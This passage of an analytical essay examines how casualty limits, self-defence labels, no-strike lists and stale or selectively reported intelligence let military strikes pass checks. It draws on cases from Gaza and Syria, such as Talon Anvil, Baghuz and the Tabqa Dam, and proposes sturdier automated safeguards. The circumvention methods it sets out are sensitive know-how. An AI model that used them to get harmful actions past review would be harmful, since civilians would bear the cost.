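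The military later tightened the limits amid a global outcry. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed special permission for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than 10 civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered 10 civilians or fewer, a far looser rule than the pre-war norm.

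The law of proportionality did not change between October and January, so the limit of 20 was a choice about how much risk to accept. Tightening the limit would still fit the military's explanation if its leaders thought the danger to Israel had eased by January.

### What the death counts show

Two Israeli attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, illustrate the change. Before bombing his home in August 2014, the military telephoned neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the house as a warning. Everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the military bombed his siblings' home without warning, killing him, 20 relatives and at least one neighbour.

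The order of 7 October had also made such warnings optional, so the higher limit was not the only difference. The Jerusalem Post notes that international law does not require them, and in 2014 the warning let the target escape. The attack killed at least 21 other people, more than the Level Three limit, but the limit applies to the civilian deaths officers expect, and the military has not released its estimate.

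Across Gaza, Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, Kingsley reports. That was almost five times as many as in any comparable period the group had documented elsewhere. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* covers 606 incidents from 7 to 31 October and uses the lowest estimate of deaths for each. At least 20 civilians died in each of 65 incidents, and the average across those 65 was 33. These incidents could reflect special approvals, pre-strike estimates that were too low, or several strikes that Airwars counted as one incident. The public data do not show how common each was.

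The figures also don't isolate the effect of the higher limit. Israel said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first week, and extended families were gathering in the homes they thought safest. Airwars found that more than a third of the lethal incidents in Gaza killed at least 10 civilians, compared with just under a third in March 2017, the deadliest month of the battle for Mosul. Airwars calls the comparison imperfect because it has far more incidents from Gaza. Still, the similar shares suggest that the exceptional number of very deadly incidents in Gaza came largely from the number of attacks. A higher limit can lead to more attacks by making more targets available, as in the example of the 100 houses, but so can a broader target list.

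### Raising the value of the target

A force can get the same result without changing any limit by assigning a target a higher value, as with the governor's levels of military necessity. Suppose the limit is 5 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and 20 for a brigade commander, and a strike on a junior fighter would kill 14 civilians. The check would approve the strike if someone either raised the limit for junior fighters to 20 or recorded this man as a brigade commander.

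A higher limit for junior fighters would apply to all of them and an inspector could see it in the table of limits, whereas a false rank would affect only one man and an inspector would have to read his file to find it. On Gersten's figures, recording a low-level commander as a leader of bin Laden's importance would raise the limit from zero to 30 civilian deaths.

The Israeli order, as Kingsley describes it, changed which of the four levels was standard but kept the number attached to each level. An inspector who compared only the definitions of the levels before and after 7 October would have found no difference.

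Israeli officials quoted by Just Security acknowledged hitting targets that, in less serious fighting, they would not have considered "valuable enough" to justify the risk to civilians. They might have valued those targets more highly, or accepted more deaths for targets of the same value. A check would approve the strike either way, but the legal arguments differ. A real increase in military advantage can justify more expected harm. Without one, the extra harm is lawful only if the old limit was stricter than the law required.

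A more dangerous war can make some targets more valuable. If Hamas was preparing another attack, killing a fighter who would take part in it gave a greater military advantage than killing him in a quiet year. But the treaty rule on proportionality refers to the "concrete and direct" advantage of an attack, so a national emergency does not by itself raise the value of every money changer or sleeping recruit.

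### Policy or circumvention

The order of 7 October was a change of policy, not circumvention, under the tests set out earlier. The military's leaders issued it for a whole campaign, with a stated reason, and there is no sign that they did so to get a particular strike approved. However, the public learned of the order only 14 months later. Proportionality sets no number, so Israel's earlier limits may have been stricter than the law required. If they were, Israel was free to relax them.

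The law limits the civilian harm a strike may risk, even though it sets no fixed number of deaths. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the incidental civilian harm that an attacker may expect to cause. This ceiling, $P$, varies between attacks because it depends on the military advantage. If the limit $L$ is higher than $P$, the check will approve disproportionate strikes whose expected deaths fall between the two.

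Nobody can calculate $P$, so the software cannot check whether its limit is too high. Killing 18 civilians might be proportionate if the target is a commander directing a major attack, but not if the target is a money changer. With a flat limit of 20, the software would approve both strikes.

Suppose an automated check had enforced the usual pre-war limit of five civilian deaths until 1 p.m. and the new limit after that. At noon, it would have rejected a strike on a junior fighter with 15 civilians beside him, but at 2 p.m. it would have approved the same strike, with the same bomb and the same people in the house. The approval would have shown only that the strike complied with the new order. This is an inference, because officers made the reported decisions and there is no public evidence that software could veto strikes that exceeded the four levels.

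The strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians were far deadlier, but responsibility for them is easier to trace because a senior general or political leader had to accept the risk each time. Under the new standard, a mid-ranking officer could accept the risk of a strike that endangered 15 civilians.

### The dispute over using a number

Supporters of numerical limits argue that the limits make commanders think about civilians. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without a number, or something like it, nothing forces a discussion of how much harm is acceptable. Woods thought this especially important in air campaigns, where the people ordering strikes have little contact with those living below.

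David Deptula, the retired general who described the planning delays of 2015, argued that a limit of zero civilian deaths prolongs the war and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He added that if the law banned every attack certain to kill civilians, fighters would have a reason to surround themselves with civilians. These are good arguments against a rigid limit of zero, but they do not show that a limit of five or 10, with a quick appeal to a senior officer, would do more harm than good.

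Garlasco said the Pentagon did not check its forecasts against actual deaths, and asked what use a limit was if nobody could trust the estimate. His objection applies to a limit of any size. In March 2017 a US strike on two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, killing more than 100 civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. A low limit could not have prevented their deaths unless the estimate had included them. That is a strong reason to improve the estimates, but a limit can still stop a strike where they are reasonably accurate.

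A limit can also encourage the harm it is meant to restrict. Israeli military officials described the daily cap of 500 as a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. In the example of the 100 houses, a daily cap of 500 would stop 12 of the 90 strikes that meet the limit of 20, if officers started with the least harmful. But if they had carried out 70 strikes by evening, with 360 expected deaths, an officer who read the cap as a quota might look for more targets to use up the remaining 140. Lifting the cap removed that risk, along with the only reported limit on the total harm from all the strikes.

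Officers could misread the limit on a single strike in a similar way. The law requires feasible precautions even when the expected harm is proportionate. If a large bomb would kill 18 civilians and a smaller one would do the same job and kill three, an attacker who can use the smaller bomb must do so. A check that tests only whether the estimate is 20 or less would approve either bomb. Two senior Israeli officials told the newspaper that the air force had used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers even when a smaller munition could have killed the target. The military replied that the rules of war always governed its choice of munitions, and a senior officer said it needed heavy bombs to reach the tunnels.

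Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, rejects the claim that using a limit on the civilian deaths a strike may risk is a war crime, but warns commanders not to apply it "presumptively" or "conclusively". A strike can be unlawful below the limit or lawful above it. An automated check that approved every strike below the limit would go against that warning. A check could instead use the limit only to stop strikes or refer them to a higher authority, and leave a person to judge whether each remaining strike was proportionate.

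## Relabelling places and kinds of strike

A check applies its thresholds and limits only to the cases its rules cover. If the rules treat some kinds of strike or place differently, an operator can get a refused attack approved by relabelling the strike or its location. The limit on civilian deaths is unchanged, but the check no longer applies it to that attack.

Suppose a check applies a full set of rules to offensive strikes and a shorter set to self-defence strikes, which a force justifies by an attack or imminent threat against its own or allied troops. In this example, which uses invented numbers, analysts suspect that four men in a farm building 20 miles from the nearest allied soldier are fighters.

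| Test | Labelled offensive | Labelled self-defence |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the men are fighters | 0.75, needs 0.90 | 0.75, needs 0.70 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 7, limit 5 | no estimate required |
| Register of protected sites | searched | not searched |
| Result | refused | approved |

The label selects $\tau$, $L$ and $F$ together, so changing one entry on a form replaces all three. An inspector who compared the check's settings before and after the strike would find them identical, because the operator entered the label in a single request rather than in the settings.

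### Why self-defence strikes get fewer checks

The shorter set of rules exists for a good reason. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of American air strike. For a deliberate strike, the targeting manual assumes up to ten days of selection and vetting, and typically requires at least 24 hours. A dynamic strike, on a target that appears unexpectedly, goes through a shortened version of the same process. Self-defence strikes are not explicitly part of the process. US forces may call one in when they face a "hostile act" (an attack) or "hostile intent" (an imminent threat of one).

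Soldiers under fire sometimes need that freedom. In 2018 about 500 Russian mercenaries and pro-government Syrian troops advanced on 40 American special operators at Deir al-Zour. Air strikes killed 200 to 300 of the attackers, and no American was hurt. A rule requiring a day of vetting would have left the Americans to fight without air support.

When a strike is labelled dynamic or self-defence, operators tend to have less information about who else is in the building. Waldman and Paradis cite a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the Pentagon, which found that these strikes often lacked an intelligence file, a planned choice of weapon and a collateral damage estimate. The team that counted civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria also received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones, so the label weakens the review after the strike as well as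 the one before it.

### Talon Anvil

In December 2021 Dave Philipps, Eric Schmitt and Mark Mazzetti of the New York Times reported allegations that a unit called Talon Anvil routinely labelled its strikes as self-defence. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reprints their article. Talon Anvil was a strike cell, a small operations room that finds targets and directs aircraft onto them. It belonged to Task Force 9, the secret special operations force that ran the American ground campaign against Islamic State in Syria. The cell worked around the clock in three shifts from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people.

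Early in the campaign only high-ranking generals could approve strikes, and 74 per cent of flights returned without dropping anything. In late 2016 the new commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, let commanders on the scene approve strikes. A senior official told the reporters that within the task force the decision effectively fell to the senior enlisted soldier on shift. The cell still had to identify its targets and look for civilians before a strike, which often meant flying a drone over a site for hours.

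Two former task force members said that in early 2017 the cell found a quicker way, which was to claim that nearly every strike was self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. One of them said the reasoning was that if the rules allowed an attack on an enemy position at the front, they should also allow one on the same kind of position 10 or even 100 miles away, because it might one day be at the front. Two officers who knew the classified rules of engagement said they included a warning against using self-defence to get around the stricter rules for offensive strikes. An Air Force officer who had reviewed the task force's strikes told the Times that by late 2018 it was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of them.

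The cell also reportedly interfered with the evidence used to support the label. A former Air Force intelligence officer, who worked on hundreds of its missions from the United States, said its operators pressed analysts to report weapons that would justify a strike when the video showed none. If an analyst refused, they asked for another. The intelligence officer and a former task force member said the cell had begun turning drone cameras away just before impact. Another Air Force officer, who reviewed dozens of its strikes, at first thought wind had caused the sudden camera movements, but decided they were deliberate after seeing them repeatedly. Air Force lawyers in Qatar kept a spreadsheet comparing the cell's stated justifications with the footage. An officer who saw it said the task force appeared to be adding details that were not visible, such as a man with a gun.

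Almost all of this comes from people who would not give their names. The main sources are four current and former military officials who worked in different parts of the war and dealt with the cell on hundreds of strikes. Their accounts support one another. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes. A senior official acknowledged that "imminent threat" was extremely subjective and had led to some bad strikes, but said these were rare and that people who showed poor judgment were removed. One of the former members who criticised the cell also thought that the vast majority of its strikes had killed only enemy fighters.

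Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who had seen the classified data, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose every year the cell operated and was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Relabelling cannot explain all of this. Waldman and Paradis point out that US troops were more involved on the ground in Afghanistan, and so depended less on what allied forces told them. The individual cases are also mixed evidence. The intelligence officer recalled the cell killing three unarmed men with canvas bags in an olive grove near Manbij, far from any fighting. But he dated the strike to autumn 2016, before the reported move to self-defence claims, so it is better evidence of careless identification than of relabelling.

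If the former members are right, the operators circumvented a human procedure, and no software could have vetoed the strikes. The operators had the authority to declare self-defence and recorded the declaration, but they made it to avoid the slower rules, not because of new evidence about the targets. An automated check that relied on the operator's form for the kind of strike would have approved the same strikes. A check that also required a visible weapon would have depended on the analysts the operators were pressuring.

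### Distance from the front

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who helped set up the first American strike cells against Islamic State, answered the article in *U.S. Strike Cells* (Lieber Institute, 2022). He objected that the US standing rules set no distance from the front beyond which a hostile force cannot be attacked in self-defence. His examples were gun trucks closing in on friendly troops from miles away, an artillery piece with those troops in range, and a commander coordinating further attacks. He added that many modern wars have no clear front line to measure from.

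Bryant is right about distance, and a check that refused every self-defence claim beyond, say, five miles would leave troops exposed to artillery. But in each of his examples the enemy is doing something that threatens particular people, while the reasoning that the former task force member described requires only the possibility that a position will matter later. Bryant's own standard would rule out that reasoning, because he wrote that a vehicle merely driving down a road would not qualify without intelligence that marked its occupants as lawful targets with hostile intent. It is still disputed how often the cell had such intelligence, and the footage that could settle the question is classified.

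He also denied that the label removed the safeguards, arguing that every strike must meet the same tests of identification, risk to civilians and proportionality. That is correct as a description of the law, but it doesn't address the complaint that fewer people, with less time, were applying those tests.

Bryant has since become a prominent critic of the Pentagon, though not on this point. He was its chief of civilian harm assessment from 2024 until officials put him on leave in March 2025. In 2022 he had dismissed the idea that the Pentagon hid civilian deaths, and blamed confusion and enemy disinformation for the gap between official and outside counts. His emphasis had changed markedly by March 2026, when he told ProPublica that the "initial gut response" of all commands is to deny having killed civilians. But he told Democracy Now! the same month that the US military had upheld its standards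 until Pete Hegseth took charge, which is consistent with his defence of the strike cells. He did not take back his argument about self-defence in either interview.

### Baghuz

On 18 March 2019 Talon Anvil called in the strike that brought it to public attention, and the strike was logged as self-defence. Islamic State's last fighters were surrounded in a camp near the Syrian town of Baghuz, among tens of thousands of women and children. An American F-15 bombed a crowd beside a river bank, then bombed the people who fled.

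There was a battle that morning. According to the US Central Command statement in Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021), as many as 200 Islamic State fighters had attacked before dawn and caused more than 30 casualties among the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a US-backed, Kurdish-led militia. After 10 a.m., SDF fighters at a position in danger of being overrun asked for air strikes and reported no civilians in the area. The cell's only drone had a standard-definition camera, which also showed no civilians.

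A second drone with a better camera was overhead, sending its pictures to the operations centre in Qatar. Central Command said the cell did not know the drone was there. Three people who saw its footage told the Times that it showed two or three men with rifles near the crowd, and that the men did not appear to be manoeuvring or fighting. If so, the SDF may have been in danger from other fighters elsewhere in the camp. The self-defence label would then have fit the wider battle but not the people who were bombed.

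The Pentagon asked General Michael Garrett to review the case. U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident* (2022) summarises his findings. After his team studied 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video, he concluded that nobody had broken the rules of engagement or the law of war. The commander had validated the threat, had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were present, and did not know that civilians were within the blast radius. Garrett wrote that the commander, through no fault of his own, had relied on data that was "not fully accurate".

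Garrett rejected the claim that officers had tried to hide the strike, though he found many failures to follow reporting policy. His legal conclusion applies the usual standard of what commanders reasonably believed at the time, and leaves open whether the system should have given the commander better information. An earlier military investigation had recommended using high-definition video for similar strikes and coordinating with any other surveillance aircraft in the area. Central Command adopted both recommendations. In his notes on the statement in Just Security, Ryan Goodman infers that these precautions were feasible even for self-defence strikes.

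The count of the dead changed too. In November 2021 Central Command said that 80 people had died: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 whose status it could not determine, partly because some women and at least one child had been armed. In May 2022, when the Pentagon announced Garrett's findings, its spokesman said that the strike had killed 52 combatants (51 men and one child) and four civilians (a woman and three children), according to Arab News' *Pentagon finds no wrongdoing in 2019 Syria strike that killed civilians*. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon investigation of 2019 Syrian strike concludes with no disciplinary action* adds that two male enemies and 15 civilians (11 women and four children) were wounded.

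In those figures, every man is an enemy and every woman is a civilian, although Central Command had earlier reported armed women. Officials told the Times that the assessment had classified all adult males at the site as fighters, armed or not, much like the rule on military-age males in the drone campaign. The totals fit that account but don't prove it, since most of the men left in the camp may well have been fighters. Garrett's public summary doesn't explain what happened to the undetermined category. If ten of the 51 men were civilians, the strike killed 14 civilians instead of four.

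The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2022), a campaigning organisation, called the reported classification "deeply troubling". It argued that the Pentagon had ignored the presumption of civilian status, and asked the Pentagon to publish the full review and make amends to the victims. Human Rights Watch (2022) objected that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that most of the dead were fighters. Shiel, in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*, complained that the public could not tell whether investigators had spoken to any survivors. These criticisms concern how the Pentagon classified the dead, and do not refute Garrett's finding about what the commander believed.

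We can only infer how an automated check would have treated the request. It would have received the label "self-defence", a report of no civilians and a video feed that showed none. Even under the rules for offensive strikes, the expected number of civilian deaths would have been zero. A correct label would not have been enough to stop this attack without the other drone's pictures.

### When a protected building can be attacked

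A civilian building can also lose its protection from attack. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, this happens when the building makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school with a mortar team on its roof can meet that test. If the team leaves for good and nothing else about the school serves the enemy, it is a civilian building again. People inside who are not fighters remain civilians throughout, so the attacker must still weigh the harm to them and take precautions.

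Some sites, such as hospitals and dams, have extra protection. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it to harm the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties, and normally only after a warning has been ignored for a reasonable time. Treating wounded fighters does not count as harming the enemy. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions generally forbids attacking a dam, even one that is a military objective, if the attack could release the water and cause severe civilian losses. The United States is not a party to the treaty.

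If there is doubt about whether a house, school or other place that normally serves civilians is being used for military purposes, Article 52(3) requires an attacker to presume that it is not. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* quotes a critic who feared that later lawyers would give "doubt" and "presume" their everyday meanings and keep raising the standard. Software designers would have to state explicitly how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption.

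### The Tabqa Dam

On 26 March 2017 Task Force 9 bombed the Tabqa Dam, a site on the US military's no-strike list. The 18-storey dam held back a 25-mile reservoir on the Euphrates, above a valley where hundreds of thousands of people lived. Islamic State controlled the dam, and a US-backed force was trying to take it. A military report had warned against bombing it because a flood might kill tens of thousands of people.

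The decision would normally have gone far up the chain of command. Two former senior officials told the New York Times that the task force avoided this by calling the strike self-defence (article reprinted by Jordan News as *A dam in Syria was on a ‘No-Strike’ list*). A military report on the request mentions no enemy fire and no heavy casualties, and gives the purpose as "terrain denial", or keeping the enemy from using a position. Dam workers said they had seen no heavy fighting that day. Waldman and Paradis thought it unclear whether the strike was formally dynamic or self-defence.

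Central Command denied that anyone had sidestepped procedures. Its spokesman said the bombs had hit only the towers attached to the dam, the command had approved limited strikes on the towers in advance, and analysts had not expected such strikes to damage the dam's structure. The dam did not collapse, which he took as proof that the analysis was right. But the bombing destroyed equipment that controlled the flow of water, and the reservoir rose 50 feet before engineers, working under an emergency ceasefire, opened the floodgates. Workers also found an unexploded American bunker-buster bomb five floors down in the control tower. Experts told the Times that the whole dam might have failed if the bomb had exploded.

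The command's defence depends on how it divides up the site. An automated check would approve an attack on a tower if its map protected only the dam wall, but refuse it if the map protected everything needed to release water safely. Neither result would depend on a self-defence label, so the map's boundary and the label were two possible ways to get the same attack past the no-strike list. However, Islamic State used protected sites as firing positions and weapons stores, and a list that allowed no exceptions would have given it permanent shelter. An exception for the towers alone could be reasonable if it limited the size and type of bomb.

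### Power targets in Gaza

The Israeli military has had a category of "power targets" that consists largely of prominent civilian buildings, including universities, banks, government offices and residential towers in city centres. Yuval Abraham, the journalist who later reported on Lavender, described the category in +972 and Local Call in November 2023, drawing on current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Three sources who had worked on such strikes said the aim was to put "civil pressure" on Hamas by shocking the population. By the military's own figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets.

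The target files usually contained some connection to Hamas or another armed group. One former intelligence official said that Hamas is everywhere in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could find a way. The military said that it attacks only military targets and that Hamas places its people and equipment among civilians. Both accounts could be accurate, because a tower may contain a real Hamas office and the people who chose it may still have done so for the effect its fall would have on everyone else. The legal question would then be what military advantage came from destroying the office, and pressure on civilians does not count as a military advantage.

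In an invented example, a tower has 40 flats, one of which is a command post. Lawyers disagree about whether one military room makes a whole building a military objective. If a check treats the building as a single object labelled "military", it records no damage to civilian property, even though the strike would destroy 39 homes. If it treats each flat as an object, it records the loss of those homes and may refuse the strike or look for a smaller weapon. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the military could attack such towers only when they were empty. An evacuation would bring the expected deaths close to zero under either labelling, so a check that counted only deaths would miss the loss of the homes. The sources described targets that people chose and approved, and there is no evidence that any veto used the category.

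### Zones where location decides who is a fighter

Operators can also label a place in a way that changes the status of everyone in it. In March 2017, before an allied offensive, Talon Anvil sent a drone over the Syrian farming town of Karama at about four in the morning. According to the former Air Force intelligence officer, an operator wrote to the analysts that all civilians had fled, that anyone left was an enemy fighter, and that the cell wanted to use up all the drone's weapons.

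Ground forces had passed on a tip that one building was an enemy training centre. Sensors picked up an enemy phone or radio in the neighbourhood but could not narrow its location to a single block. The officer said the cell ordered a self-defence strike without waiting for confirmation, and that infrared cameras then showed women and children staggering out. His team counted 23 people dead or badly wounded and 30 with lighter injuries, very probably civilians. A special operations official told the Times that strikes on the town on 8 March had killed 16 fighters and no civilians. Local media reported between seven and 14 deaths over two days. In 2019 the coalition acknowledged one wounded man, at a position a block away. No outside group has investigated, and the officer's video and chat records remain classified.

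Israeli soldiers have described a more lasting zone north of the Netzarim corridor, a strip that the military held across Gaza. In accounts published by the newspaper Haaretz in December 2024, soldiers and officers who had served around the corridor called the area a "kill zone" and said troops shot anyone who entered. One officer said the zone extended as far as a sniper could see. Another recalled an announcement that his division had killed more than 200 militants, when intelligence had confirmed only ten of the dead as known Hamas operatives. The rest may have included fighters unknown to intelligence services, but nobody had established that they were militants. The military replied that its forces in the corridor followed orders approved at the highest level.

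An army may close an area and warn people to leave, but civilians who stay or wander in do not lose their protection. The assumption that everyone left is a fighter also fails arithmetically, even after a very successful evacuation. Suppose a town had 10,000 residents, 98 per cent of them have left, and 50 fighters have moved in. The chance that a person chosen at random is a fighter is

$$\frac{50}{50 + 200} = 0.20.$$

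Location alone could reach a threshold of 0.90 only if no more than five residents remained, so 99.95 per cent would have to leave. The people most likely to stay include the old, the sick and those looking after them.

The ethical governor also had "kill zones", but the drone could attack only inside them and still had to identify each target as an enemy. In Karama and around Netzarim, according to the witnesses, the zone replaced identification. A check that used "person inside the zone" as its target class would read a position from its sensors, find with near certainty that the person was inside, and approve the strike. It would calculate zero expected civilian deaths for any strike within the boundary.

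### Testing the label

A check cannot enforce a rule that depends on whether a strike is in self-defence if it accepts that label from the person requesting the strike. Testing the claim would require data on who is under threat, where they are, which enemy threatens them and what that enemy is doing. Just Security's *Questions on the Baghuz Strikes* asked the Pentagon how it verifies that a partner force faces an imminent threat, and whether anything ensures that strike logs match the video. An automated check would have to address both questions. It would need, at a minimum, the positions of friendly troops from a tracking system that the strike cell does not control, and a description of the target from someone other than the requester.

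Time is a better measure than distance, for the reasons Bryant gave. The shortcut exists because review takes too long, so the check could compare the time before the enemy can strike with the time an ordinary review would take. In these invented cases, a shortened review takes 20 minutes:

| Target | Earliest possible attack | Time for review? |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery piece with allied troops in range | under 1 minute | no |
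| Gun trucks 15 miles away, closing at 30 miles an hour | 30 minutes | yes |
| Position 100 miles away that may matter next month | weeks | yes |

The check would grant the shortcut to the first and send the others for review. It would establish only whether anyone had time to look for civilians before striking, not whether the strikes were lawful. "Imminent" in the US standing rules does not necessarily mean immediate, and an attack on the trucks might well qualify as self-defence. The estimate could be wrong. If the trucks could do 60 miles an hour, they would arrive in 15 minutes, before the review finished, so a cautious designer would use their top speed.

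The "self-defence" label also covers two different legal ideas. The Intercept (2025) reports that President Trump justified the attacks on alleged drug boats partly by citing the United States' inherent right of self-defence in international law. That claim concerns when a state may use force at all, and does not imply that a boat was about to fire on American troops. A check with a single box for "self-defence" could therefore give such a campaign the exemption meant for soldiers under attack.

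For a building, the check would need evidence of the specific military use, which part of the building is involved and when someone last saw that use. The label could then expire, after six hours for a mortar team or several weeks for a command bunker, and the building would become protected again unless someone renewed the evidence. For a zone, the check could treat a person's location as a reason to look more closely, but not as evidence that the person is a fighter.

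Most of the delay in the human process comes from finding a lawyer, waking a general or watching a house for hours. A computer can search a no-strike list in under a second, so engineers have little reason to exempt self-defence strikes from that check just because the human rules do. At Tabqa, such a search could have flagged the dam before the first bomb fell. The commander could have overridden the warning if troops were about to die, and the log would have recorded the override. A collateral damage estimate is harder to keep in an emergency because someone has to find out who is in the area, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

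## Supplying selective, stale or crude information

A check with sound definitions, strict limits and honest labels can still approve the wrong attack if it receives bad information about the target. Four faults in that information can turn a refusal into an approval:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Withholding contrary evidence | An analyst reports a man's calls to a fighter but leaves out that the two are cousins |
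| Repeating a query until the answer suits | Two analysts see no rifle, so the operator asks a third |
| Using old data | The check receives last night's count of the people in a house |
| Substituting a cheap estimate for observation | Staff apply a district average to a house that nobody has watched |

Only withholding has to be deliberate, since nobody can hold back evidence they have never seen. But haste can also keep evidence from being considered. In the fictional case from Airwars, a machine-translated text message triggered an emergency procedure that left the analyst too little time to read all the evidence against Christo. If the unread part included a reason to doubt his score, the analyst missed it just as if someone had deleted it.

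People usually repeat a query when they are dissatisfied with the first answer, and they may honestly believe the first analyst missed something. They may use old data or crude estimates only because they are short of time or staff. Using such information becomes circumvention when someone chooses it because better information would lead to a refusal.

### Passing on only the positive reports

Suppose an analyst who watches video of an unarmed man wrongly reports a weapon 10 per cent of the time. An operator shows the video to several analysts and passes on a report only if it is positive. If the analysts' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ analysts reports a weapon that is not there is

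$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

That is 10 per cent with one analyst, 27 per cent with three and 41 per cent with five, even though none of the analysts has lied or become less careful.

Even a check that calculates perfectly from its inputs cannot correct for selective information. Suppose half the men seen in similar circumstances are armed, analysts notice a real weapon 90 per cent of the time, and the check requires a probability of at least 0.90 that a target is armed. The first two analysts see no weapon, but the third does.

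| What the operator sends | Probability that the man is armed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The third report alone | 0.90 | approved |
| A note that at least one of three analysts saw a weapon | 0.79 | refused |
| All three reports | 0.10 | refused |

Each calculation is correct for the information in its row. The first is misleading about the man in the video because it omits two reports, each of which is as strong evidence against a weapon as the supplied report is for one. Including the fact that the operator had asked three people would have been enough for the check to refuse, even without the contents of the other two reports.

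Real analysts' errors are not fully independent, because they watch the same footage and a shadow that looks like a rifle to one may look like a rifle to all. If they always made identical mistakes, asking five would produce a false report no more often than asking one, so the true figure for five probably lies between 10 and 41 per cent. Pressure of the kind Talon Anvil reportedly put on its analysts could push it higher. If that pressure raised each analyst's error rate to 20 per cent, five independent analysts would produce at least one false report 67 per cent of the time.

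A second opinion is still useful if the check receives both opinions. The bias comes from asking again only after a "no".

Software can repeat a query in this biased way without anyone intending it. The ethical governor's drone, for example, takes a better look only at targets below the threshold. If its perception system judged each view separately, and wrongly passed a civilian in 10 per cent of views, a civilian viewed up to five times would face the same 41 per cent risk. This is an inference from the published design. A system that combined the evidence from all its views could avoid much of the problem.

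### Old sightings of people who move

In mid-November 2023 the Israeli air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him seven hours before the strike, Kingsley reports. He had since left, and the strike killed two women. Eight officers said that there were so many attacks that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike.

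A certainty score loses value with time, and the loss can be quick. Suppose officers are 95 per cent sure that a man is in a house, and that he has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in each hour. If he does not come back, the chance that he is still there after $t$ hours is

$$0.95 \times 0.9^t.$$

The probability that the target is still there drops below a threshold of 0.90 after about half an hour and reaches 0.45 after seven hours. A check given the original 0.95, but not the time of the sighting, would approve the strike throughout. The old count of bystanders would also be unreliable, because relatives come home in the evening and displaced families move in.

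Some of the records officers used to find people were also out of date. Six officers said that Israel's databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses sometimes contained old entries, which made officers more likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter. Even a recent phone location could lead them to the wrong person if the phone had changed hands.

### How Israel estimated who was at home

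The Israeli military had accurate but slow ways to find out who was near a target. Officers sometimes hacked a man's phone and listened to the conversations around him. They could sometimes work out which way he was facing and how many floors he had climbed. They also sometimes tried to trace the phones of the other people who had lived in the target's building before the war, which could take more than an hour.

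Early in the war, officers often lacked the time for such methods when they were tracking low-ranking militants. According to 17 soldiers and officials, they routinely used a statistical model instead. It worked in four steps:

1. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks.
2. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached mobile phone towers.
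3. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents had left.
4. Officers assumed that the residents of a target building had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector.

If $R$ people lived in a building before the war and $d$ is the sector's departure rate, the estimated number still inside is

$$N = R(1 - d).$$

This is a sensible way to estimate how many people remain in a district, for example to plan food deliveries. It is far less suitable for deciding whether to bomb one house, because the last step uses no information about who is in the building now.

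The phone data were also unreliable, because people in Gaza often had no electricity or network and a signal can place a phone in the neighbouring district. If half the people who stayed in a sector could not charge their phones, the model would estimate only half the true number.

### The Malaka house

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit the three-storey house of the Malaka family in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. The military told the New York Times that it was trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the family had lived in the house before the war. Two brothers who survived, Hazem and Nidal Malaka, said that dozens of relatives had since moved in and that 52 people were on the bottom two floors when the strike hit. By their count, at least 42 of them died, including Hazem's pregnant wife, his son and his daughter.

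Zeitoun had largely emptied by then. Kingsley does not give its departure rate, but with an assumed rate of 80 per cent the model predicts

$$16 \times (1 - 0.80) = 3.2,$$

or about three people. The brothers' figure is 16 times higher. An automated check with a limit of five civilian deaths would have approved the strike on the model's estimate. On the brothers' count, even a limit of 20 would have stopped it.

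A more accurate departure rate could not have fixed the estimate. The model starts from the number of pre-war residents and does not separately account for people who move in, so it would have predicted only 16 people even if nobody had left Zeitoun. It could have predicted more only if phone use in the sector had risen above its pre-war level, which is unlikely in a district that most people had left.

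The military has not published its own estimate for the house, so officers may have used another method. Tracing phones might have produced an even worse estimate. Service providers announced a loss of phone reception across Gaza several hours before the strike, so an officer who looked for the pre-war residents' phones might have found none and concluded that the house was empty, even though a phone count can't show how many people are inside when the network is down.

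The death toll depends on the brothers' account. They drew a family tree for the newspaper with the victims' names and backgrounds, and supplied photographs. Hazem said most of the dead do not appear in official records because their bodies remained under the rubble and never reached a hospital. If so, testing the model against hospital records would have missed most of its error in this case.

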